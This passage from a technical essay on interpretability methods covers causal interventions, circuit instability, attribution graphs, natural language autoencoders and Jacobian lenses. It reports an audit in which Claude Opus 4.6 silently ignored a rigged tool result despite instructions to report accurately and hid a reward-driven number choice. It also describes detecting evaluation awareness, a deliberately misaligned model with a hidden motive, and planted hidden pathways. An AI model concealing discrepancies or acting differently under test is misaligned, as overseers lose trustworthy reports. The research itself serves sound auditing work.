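where m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the second minus the first. At λ = 1 the component has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other prompt. Here is what the formula gives for a component with an activation of 2 on the Dallas prompt:

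| Activation on the Oakland prompt | λ when set to 0 | λ when set to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −7 |

If the component is inactive for Oakland, ablating it is equivalent to a full swap between the prompts. But if it is fairly active for both, ablation changes its activity by much more than the difference between Dallas and Oakland. Responses followed the straight-line rule only between 1 and −1 and levelled off beyond that. Negative steering is outside this range in both rows, so its effect is a poor guide to how much the component normally contributes.

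For the Dallas prompt, a careful test would use at least the midpoint and the Oakland value, and check whether the answer shifts steadily between them. A large effect within that range is good evidence that the component matters.

### States the model never meets

Interventions can also put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is common, even when every inserted number is normal on its own. For example, suppose two activations normally stay within a circle of radius 1, and one prompt gives (1, 0) while another gives (0, 1). Combining the first number from the first prompt with the second number from the second prompt gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

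This is harmless when the unnatural part lies in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, because it then has no effect on the answer. But it can mislead the researcher if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on real prompts. The intervention may then produce exactly the predicted answer, and the researcher will take this as confirmation of the proposed mechanism, even though that mechanism played no part in producing the answer.

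Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such false successes. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways were designed to stay inactive on every normal prompt in the study. When an intervention produced the expected answer, they could switch off the planted pathways and see whether the answer reversed. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" and matching a verb to its subject.

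One way to detect false successes is to measure how far the altered activity is from natural activity at the place of the intervention. On the pronoun task, this did worse than guessing because the false successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones. The usual distance measures rated a false success as farther from natural activity than a genuine one only 21 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the model and type of pathway.

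Liu and Chen did better by testing the effect on later neurons. They forced these neurons to stay within the ranges seen on normal prompts with the same answer, then measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. If an intervention puts "she" ahead by 5 logits and this restriction cuts the lead to 1, most of the effect depended on abnormal activity. When the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges, this test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82 to 100 percent of the time. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

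In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. This is reassuring, but the check can't rule out abnormal combinations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on the verb task when a training procedure searched for successful interventions but could not use the directions known to carry the answer. Similar searches often found the planted pathways in the models that had them. Searching for a setting that works, already a problem for the statistics, can therefore also lead to the wrong mechanism.

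Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Such experiments can show that a feature is able to control the answer, but they are weak evidence that it did so on the original prompt.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these concerns into two conditions for calling an explanation faithful. The first is agreement, which means that the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. If Δ is the observed change in the answer's logit and Δ̂ is the predicted change, then

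|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is the largest error the researcher will accept. Suppose the explanation assigns 6 logits of support for "Austin" to the route through Texas, and suppressing the route lowers the logit by 4. The direction is right, but the error is 2. The explanation passes if ξ is 3 and fails if it is 1, so the researcher has to set ξ before the test.

The second condition is validity, which means that the model's training has prepared it for the altered states. For changes to internal concepts, Madsen and colleagues take this to mean that the altered values stay within the range the model normally produces.

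The researchers work at Guide Labs, which trains models to meet these conditions from the start. They argue that explanations added after training aren't guaranteed to meet them. In their own model, Steerling-8B, each logit is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder, so an explanation based on those contributions matches the model's computation at that step by design. The sum reveals little about how the earlier layers arrived at those concepts, and the researchers don't claim that the rest of the model is transparent.

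Ordinary models can't fully meet the validity condition because they weren't trained on altered activations. Keeping each feature within its observed range is a reasonable substitute, though it still allows abnormal combinations of features. Negative steering fails even this weaker condition because it pushes features outside that range. Most published tests of attribution graphs meet the agreement condition only loosely, since they predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

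In a stricter Dallas test, the researcher would set the Texas features to 0 and the California features to their values on the Oakland prompt, and would state beforehand how far the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento" should move. If "Sacramento" becomes the top answer only when the California features are several times stronger than on the Oakland prompt, the explanation may still be right, but the test mainly shows that those features can be made to change the answer.

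## Ruling out false and rival explanations

A wrong explanation can pass every test its author ran if the correct explanation predicts the same results. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", as the two-step explanation predicts. But suppose the "Texas" features actually meant "the answer is Austin" and the "California" features meant "the answer is Sacramento". Then the replacement would also have produced "Sacramento", without the model using a state as an intermediate step.

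To distinguish the two explanations, the researcher could make the same replacement while asking a different question, such as what the largest city is in the state containing Dallas. The correct answer is Houston. If the features represent states, the model should now say "Los Angeles". If they represent capitals, it should move towards "Sacramento" or stay with "Houston".

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

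Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that predicted social emotions.

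One of their experiments used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity in each layer of BERT, an older language model. At every layer, they did much better than guessing. The researchers then randomised BERT's weights 100 times and trained new probes on each copy. The probes trained on the real model did not do significantly better than the new ones at any layer.

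This doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment. Words such as "awful" already carry a lot of information about a review, and some of it remains after the text goes through random layers. Comparing the real model with random copies, instead of with guessing, separates what the model computed from what was already in the text. On a test of parts of speech, BERT's middle layers did beat the random copies.

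Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which explanations are in the running, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then

L(e) = average over q of D(model's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where q is a question such as "What happens to the logit of 'Austin' without this group?" and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation has the lowest error, and the researcher reports how uncertain that choice is and which other explanations tie with it. A researcher could still pick questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice.

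### When several explanations fit equally well

In an example from the same paper, a tiny network receives an input of 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we test explanations by deleting everything outside them, "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B together" all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation still leaves a tie between "A alone" and "B alone".

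Forcing a unit on does help distinguish the explanations. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1. The explanation "B alone" predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both units. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted how many explanations fit equally well in networks small enough to list every candidate. One network had learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, each with an average of about 536 possible interpretations, which makes roughly 45,000 pairs of circuit and interpretation. When they started from candidate algorithms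 and looked for parts of the network that could carry them out, they found 159 mappings that fitted. The counts grew with the size of the network.

In real language models too, different circuits can explain the same behaviour equally well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that could name the recipient in a sentence about two people, with a penalty for reusing links the search had already found. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 links and shared only 96, or 4.1 percent of the links in either. With every other link set to zero, each circuit always scored the right name above the other. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 links in common.

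Circuits that overlap by only 4 percent can still share a small part that gets most of the answers right by itself. Chen and colleagues intersected many of their circuits, and the 11 links that remained got over 90 percent of the answers right on their own. Three links were enough for 86.7 percent. When the researchers banned all three, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, though it did find good ones when each order of the two names counted as a separate task. These results complicate their conclusion that the task has no single mechanism.

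A circuit may also be able to do a task alone without being the one the model uses. A search that selects for correct answers may assemble a circuit that works only when thousands of other links are set to zero.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for equally good explanations of the same answer. Yavuz was following up an example in Cammarata's essay, where removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz used three much smaller models and two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

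This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

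A set of 12 neurons can change the model's answer even if the model did not need all 12, or those 12 in particular.

### Results that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how researchers remove the rest of the model. They re-tested the best-known circuit for the recipient task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it preserved 87 percent of the right name's lead over the wrong one. Other reasonable choices, such as removing links instead of whole components, or using values from another prompt instead of averages, gave scores above 100 percent or below 0.

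The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the original value. For example, a small compiled model like the one in AgenticInterpBench calculates the fraction of "x" letters so far, and one of its links carries only the position of each letter. Setting that link to zero destroys the position, so the link seems essential. Replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the third letter is third in every prompt. Both results are correct, but the first tests whether the model uses the link at all, and the second tests whether the link carries anything that differs between prompts. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

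Newer work finds that the circuits change, as well as their scores. Chen and colleagues ran one search method with two kinds of ablation. The circuits averaged 353 links when removed links took their values from another prompt, and 2,195 when those values were set to zero. With another search method, changing only the people's names in the prompts changed the circuit.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this instability more systematically in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They calculated the overlap between two circuits as the fraction of all their links that appear in both. The average overlap was 0.56 when they randomly redrew the example prompts and 0.80 when they paraphrased them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under redrawing is at least 0.8.

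Changing the method's settings could alter the circuits more. On a task about comparing years, two versions of one method found circuits with 10 and 28 links that had only three in common, although each disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts. Some other comparisons are less informative. The Llama circuits for the recipient task had at most 12 links and disagreed with the model at least 69 percent of the time, so their instability is not surprising.

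Explaining a single output avoids part of this problem, because a researcher can compute the exact effect of changing a component for one prompt and one chosen replacement value. Across prompts, Méloux and colleagues found that the exact effect of a link typically varied by about half its average, and fast gradient-based estimates varied even more. This fits the ACC++ finding that different prompts for one task use different circuits. The explanation of "Austin" can therefore be correct even though it may not generalise to other prompts. The effect still depends on the replacement value, so the explanation has to state which value was used.

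### Agreement across dictionaries, training runs and wordings

If an attribution graph describes the model, another researcher using a different set of features should get roughly the same explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared graphs made of transcoder features with graphs made of neurons and found that many feature nodes had a matching neuron that had similar connections and promoted similar tokens. In the last third of the layers, near copies of neurons made up at least 40 percent of the nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. In early layers the share was a third or less, so agreement there is likely to be worse.

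Agreement between training runs looks weaker, since most features did not recur when each transcoder was trained a second time. Those that did accounted for 30 percent of feature activity in the smallest transcoder and only 14 percent in the largest. Most of the features active at the layer studied would therefore have no close counterpart in another run.

This is worrying, but most of an explanation could still stay the same. Two training runs could divide "Texas" into different features that still add up to a Texas group with the same role. The explanation's stability depends on whether the groups and the links between them survive, but no published study seems to have compared whole graphs across training runs.

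Patel and colleagues found a Texas group in Gemma-2-2B on the Dallas prompt, and so did Birardi and Paulo, with a different kind of transcoder. This is some informal evidence, but it is weaker than two independent discoveries because both teams used a language model that could easily have guessed that Texas was relevant.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* traced five prompts for each of 97 entities, all asking for the same answer in different words. The graphs shared more features than chance would predict, though with so many features to choose from, even a small overlap can exceed chance. A shared feature was most active on the same token between 85 and 98 percent of the time. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) also reports a stable core of features across prompts, but its graphs trace an internal concept rather than an output.

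Yavuz's results are stronger because they come from interventions. The neuron subsets' effects on the original question and on its rewordings had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 in all three models, so the neurons that mattered most for one wording also mattered most for the others.

### Controls to run

The first control is to compare the chosen components with random ones. Suppose that suppressing a "Texas" supernode lowers the probability of "Austin" from 0.65 to 0.20 (the numbers are invented). The researcher draws 200 random groups with the same number of features, in the same layers and at the same positions, and with similar total activity, then suppresses each by the same amount. If 8 of them lower the probability at least as far, the p-value is

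p = (1 + 8) / (1 + 200) = 9/201 ≈ 0.045

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend this formula. The extra 1s count the real result among the draws, which prevents a p-value of zero. Matching for activity matters because suppressing barely active features does almost nothing, so nearly any supernode would have a larger effect than they do.

The Texas supernode's p-value of 0.045 passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is much weaker evidence if the researcher tested ten supernodes and reported the best one. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005, and the Texas supernode then fails. With only 200 random groups, the lowest possible p-value is 1/201, just under 0.005, so the supernode could pass only if no random group matched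 it. With 1,000 groups, it could pass with up to four matches.

Comparing a supernode with random groups can't show whether it carries anything specific to the prompt. In another experiment, Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose capitals from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rewordings and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions, almost nothing changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these nearly constant values, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about a particular country or city.

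The researcher therefore needs a comparison based on content as well as a random one. For the Dallas prompt, the researcher could replace the Texas group's values with its values from the same question about Houston, which should change little, and then with its values from the question about Oakland, which should weaken "Austin".

Another control is to run the labelling and grouping steps on an untrained copy of the model, even though it won't answer "Austin" and so has no output to explain. If a language model finds equally coherent groups in the untrained copy, coherence is not evidence about the trained model. This control is easier with neurons than with transcoder features, because a transcoder trained on the trained model's activations wouldn't fit the untrained copy, and the researcher would have to train another.

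The researcher should then write down the best rival explanation and find a test for which the two explanations predict different results, as with the question about the largest city. Another rival is that the model memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, which the swap from Texas to California already tests.

The researcher then fixes the groups, strengths and layers, and tries new wordings and new cities. Yavuz's neuron groups did well on part of this test. When set to each new question's own first-step values, they had much less effect on unrelated questions than on their own questions. But setting them to values from an unrelated two-step question also removed typically 85 to 92 percent of the right answer's lead, so part of the original effect was general disruption rather than a specific push towards "Simba".

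Finally, the researcher counts the failures, including every prompt, supernode, strength and range of layers that didn't work. Without this count, nobody can correct for the number of tests.

### Which explanations get published

Lindsey and colleagues provide a rough count of this kind, estimating that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate reflects how satisfied the researchers were, not how often the graphs were right.

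Suppose a team traces 100 prompts, and the graph captures the real mechanism for 20 of them (these numbers are also invented). Of the other 80 graphs, 75 make no sense and the team drops them, but 5 happen to suggest a neat explanation. The team publishes 25 explanations, and one in five is false, even though only one in 16 of the bad graphs led to one. Interventions would catch some of the 5 false explanations, but not those for which a rival explanation predicts the same test results.

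Selecting which cases to publish also distorts the picture of how models work. Graphs fail most often when the key computation happens in attention or the prompt is unusual, so published cases probably overrepresent computations like the Dallas one, with a few clear steps between nameable concepts. A random sample, like the 25 poems in the rhyme-planning test, avoids this.

### A record of contributions is not a program

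An attribution graph that passes all these controls still lists only the results of a model's operations on one prompt. A computational graph lists the operations themselves, so anyone can use it to calculate the output for a new input. Bushnaq and colleagues draw this distinction under the heading "Explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs".

In the earlier invented example, the Dallas feature's contribution of 1.5 to the Texas feature holds only for this prompt. If "Oakland" replaces "Dallas", the graph can't produce the new activations or attention pattern. Even for the original prompt, the graph can't compute the answer by itself, because the activations, attention patterns and error corrections all come from running the model. The edges add up to the logit of "Austin" because the researcher built the graph from that run.

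Bushnaq and colleagues also object that transcoders use different kinds of functions from the model's own, so it is hard to relate an explanation made of transcoder features to the model's weights and nonlinear steps. They say this makes it harder to edit a model precisely or to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar text.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements support this concern. They compared how a transcoder and the MLP it imitates respond to small changes in their input. At one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that nearly copy neurons accounted for almost all of this similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore give roughly the right output for a prompt but respond quite differently from the MLP when the input changes. This fits how the replacement model drifts from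 the original after an intervention.

Attribution graphs can still be useful despite these problems. Bushnaq and colleagues draw them too, using pieces of the model's weights as nodes. They can run the model with only some of those pieces, which ties the graph more closely to the model's real computation. As a proof of concept, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

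A graph is useful for finding candidate steps, including unexpected ones, and for choosing which of thousands of features to test. It can support the claim that Texas features contributed a certain amount to "Austin" on this prompt, with attention held fixed. Showing that the model would have said "Sacramento" if those features had represented California requires intervening on the model itself.

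## Describing internal states in sentences

Translating the model's state at one position directly into words is quicker than tracing a graph and labelling its features. The resulting description, called a readout, is much easier to read than a graph but harder to trust. At the final "is" of the Dallas prompt, for example, the state is the residual stream after a chosen layer, and a readout might describe it as "a question about a state capital, probably in Texas".

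### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model to convert its internal state into text and back. The verbalizer describes the state in text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA).

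The researchers run the target model on ordinary text and save the residual stream at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through for their main Claude models. They insert the saved numbers into the verbalizer's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all. The reconstructor reads these and outputs its own list of numbers. Training tries to reduce

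error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original list and ĥ is the rebuilt one.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which moves its output closer to h. The verbalizer produces words, so the error can't be backpropagated through it in the same way, and it is trained with reinforcement learning instead. It writes several descriptions of the same state, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more likely.

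Plain copies of the model were a bad starting point because the verbalizer had never received a mid-layer state as input and wrote nonsense. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to read a piece of text and imagine what a language model would use to predict the next word. The descriptions therefore start as one model's guesses about another, and they keep the style of those summaries throughout training.

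The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average state. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Training on the summaries brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8.

The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or about 576 GPU-hours. That is far less than Ameisen and colleagues' estimate for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, but the NLA reads only one layer. It also writes about 500 tokens for each state it describes, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

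### What good reconstruction shows

A high FVE shows that the description contains information the reconstructor can use, but the description may still be false, or a person may not get the same information from it. The two copies could develop a private code that conveys information through the order of the passages or an odd choice of words. In early runs without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

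To look for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Rewriting the descriptions to be coherent, or cutting them to two or three sentences, lowered it much more. Both changes remove information, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code.

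Training can also reward false statements. Suppose the verbalizer outputs "the text mentions Houston" for the Dallas prompt. Because both cities are in Texas, the reconstructor may reproduce the original numbers more closely from this than from a true but vague statement such as "the text mentions a place". An NLA trained only to reduce the error would then learn to name the wrong city.

An FVE of 0.7 also leaves 30 percent of the variance unexplained, and nothing guarantees that the missing part is unimportant.

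### Invented details

The researchers tested NLAs for three Claude models in five settings where they could work out in advance what the state should contain, such as a user's occupation that is clear from the conversation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent, so it had nearly all of its ability before reinforcement learning began. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs with each other but don't show that an NLA is better than reading the transcript.

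Many of the specific claims in the descriptions are false, and the proportion of false claims stays roughly flat during training. The NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Its description of a couplet about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt.

The descriptions are right more often about the theme of a text than about names or quotations, and most of their false claims are at least related to the subject. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens are also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to tell whether any single claim is true.

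These checks work only for claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the transcript. There is no record of whether a model represented a user as Russian or a task as a test, so the researchers could only change the situation and see whether the descriptions changed as expected.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses sentence descriptions of a model's internal states to detect evaluation awareness, which means that the model represents its situation as a test. For each transcript, it describes the model's state at 50 random tokens of the response and flags the transcript if any description refers to a test. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was 26 percent for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16 percent for a test of destructive coding, and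 less than 1 percent for real conversations.

The comparison with real conversations is essential for ruling out grader error. With 50 descriptions per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts. Errors that common would also have shown up in the real conversations, so they can't explain the 26 percent.

More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations where the researchers tried them. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. But the verbalizer is a copy of a model that has learned what benchmarks look like, so it may sometimes detect the style of a test question when the target model has not inferred anything from it. More realistic prompts would make this less frequent too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend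 using the rates only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

### A wrong tool result, from observation to check

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. During automated tests, Opus sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

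The transcript could mean that Opus misread the tool's output, worked out the answer again afterwards, or planned to hide the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that Opus had calculated 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

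In an attribution graph of the answer, features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus was still reading the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result. Both fed into the final answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

The graph supports the claim that Opus calculated the answer early. It also shows that the two numbers competed, which the descriptions did not show. The graph is much less informative about deception. The only evidence for that is the position of a few words in the descriptions, which come from a method known to invent details.

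In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in a different language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language the model would switch to and hardly mentioned others. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples in the training data.

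This result is impressive because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about something outside the model. It doesn't show how the model got from "this user is Russian" to a reply in Russian, but fixing the problem didn't require knowing that.

Researchers can also test an NLA's description directly by editing it, having the reconstructor turn both versions into numbers, and adding the difference to the model's state. When researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description of a half-finished couplet and replaced related words such as "carrot", Opus often ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and it may simply have pushed the model towards the inserted words.

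A second experiment avoids that objection. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no number for the model to copy, so the description probably captured something the model used to choose. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

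NLAs also did better than other tools in an auditing game, where an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, and agents with other tools less than 3 percent. The motive appeared in the explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model, but explanations from an NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through included only the odd behaviours the motive produced. Someone who had read only the later layer's explanations could easily have concluded that the behaviours had no common motive.

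### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic researchers published a simpler kind of readout, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). The lens lists the words that a model's state makes it more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers use it to look for a workspace, which in neuroscience means a small set of contents that many parts of the brain can use. They argue that language models have something similar.

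A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer would change if someone slightly changed each number in an earlier layer. The researchers calculate it for many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

They then apply the average to the state h they want to read:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

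The average separates what a state generally represents from what the model does with it on one prompt. As an invented example, suppose a researcher slightly strengthens the activity for Texas in three texts and records how the logits change:

| Text | Change in "Texas" | Change in "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| A question about a state capital | 1 | 4 |
| A sentence about where someone lives | 3 | 0 |
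| A list of states | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 1 |

The lens would list "Austin" above "Texas" if it used only the first text. The average puts "Texas" first, which better describes the activity itself.

An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies W directly to the earlier state. The two lenses agree in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens finds readable words in earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from each layer. It tends to miss intermediate steps, so on the Dallas prompt it would be more likely to show "Austin" than "Texas".

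In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, and finally the next piece of the word.

To test whether the lens finds something the model uses, Sonnet was prompted to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Sonnet output that word. Swapping the lens direction for soccer with the one for rugby changed the output to "Rugby".

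They also split the activity for each concept into a part made from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

If 7 percent of the variance can largely determine what a model reports, an NLA that misses 30 percent could miss something important. But the experiment tested what the model names when asked, so it doesn't show that the other 93 percent has no effect. The researchers found that with the lens part suppressed, models can still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but do poorly at more complex reasoning.

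The basic lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Two later versions are meant to be more reliable. The R-lens calculates the derivatives differently, using relevance propagation, the same family of methods as the RelP scores for neurons. Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey describe the other version, the J++ lens, in an October 2026 update from Anthropic.

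The original lens gives every position in the sample texts equal weight, although some positions produce very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts the states at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines these Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the bad clusters. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens change and filters out spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, but their short update gives no figures for the improvement.

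### Activation oracles

The output of an NLA or a lens may omit what a researcher wants to know. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal state. The training questions need known answers, so researchers often take states from conversations where an earlier instruction determined the answer. For example, if the instruction was to talk about quantum paradoxes, they can ask the oracle how the assistant is engaging the user and check whether the answer mentions quantum paradoxes.

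Oracles can be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several for Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10 percent. The oracles also gave confident but invented answers. When asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better-trained ones may do better.

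A question to an oracle can also suggest its answer. An oracle asked "Does the model represent the user as Russian?" could guess "yes" from the question alone. An NLA is given no such question, so if it mentions Russian, that is usually better evidence, and oracles are more useful for following up on it.

### Readouts and graphs on the Dallas prompt

The table shows what each method might return for the Dallas prompt. The readouts are invented, but the graph is the one Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

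| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| NLA at "is" | "A geography question asking for a state capital. The state is Texas. A city name such as Austin or Houston should follow." |
| Jacobian lens at "is" | "Texas" and "capital" in the middle layers, "Austin" in the last ones |
| Oracle, asked which state the question concerns | "Texas" |
| Attribution graph | Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin"; a second route runs directly from Dallas to Austin |

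The readouts are evidence of what the model represented, and the graph is a hypothesis about how that representation led to the answer. All three readouts could look the same if Haiku had relied entirely on the direct route and represented Texas only as a by-product. They would also look the same if both routes mattered. A reader who saw only the readouts would probably assume the two-step explanation.

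A more basic problem is that the readout may contain information that the model's state does not. The verbalizer and the oracle can each infer "Texas" from "Dallas", so either could write "Texas" even if the state at "is" represented only Dallas and a request for a capital. A lens is a single linear map, so it has much less capacity for inference. But it approximates the average effect of the later layers, which often turn "Dallas" into "Texas", so it might list "Texas" slightly before the model represents it.

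A test on the model can help with both problems. With the lens, a researcher could swap the Texas and California directions. If the internal state contains 5 units of the Texas direction and 1 of the California direction, the swap makes these 1 and 5 and changes nothing else. With the NLA, the researcher could change "Texas" to "California" in the description. The researcher should leave "Austin" as it is, because inserting "Sacramento" would push the model towards that word directly, as "mouse" may have done in the couplet. If the model then answers "Sacramento", the U.S. state it represents affects its answer. The researcher can then use the largest-city question to rule out an edit that changed only the capital.

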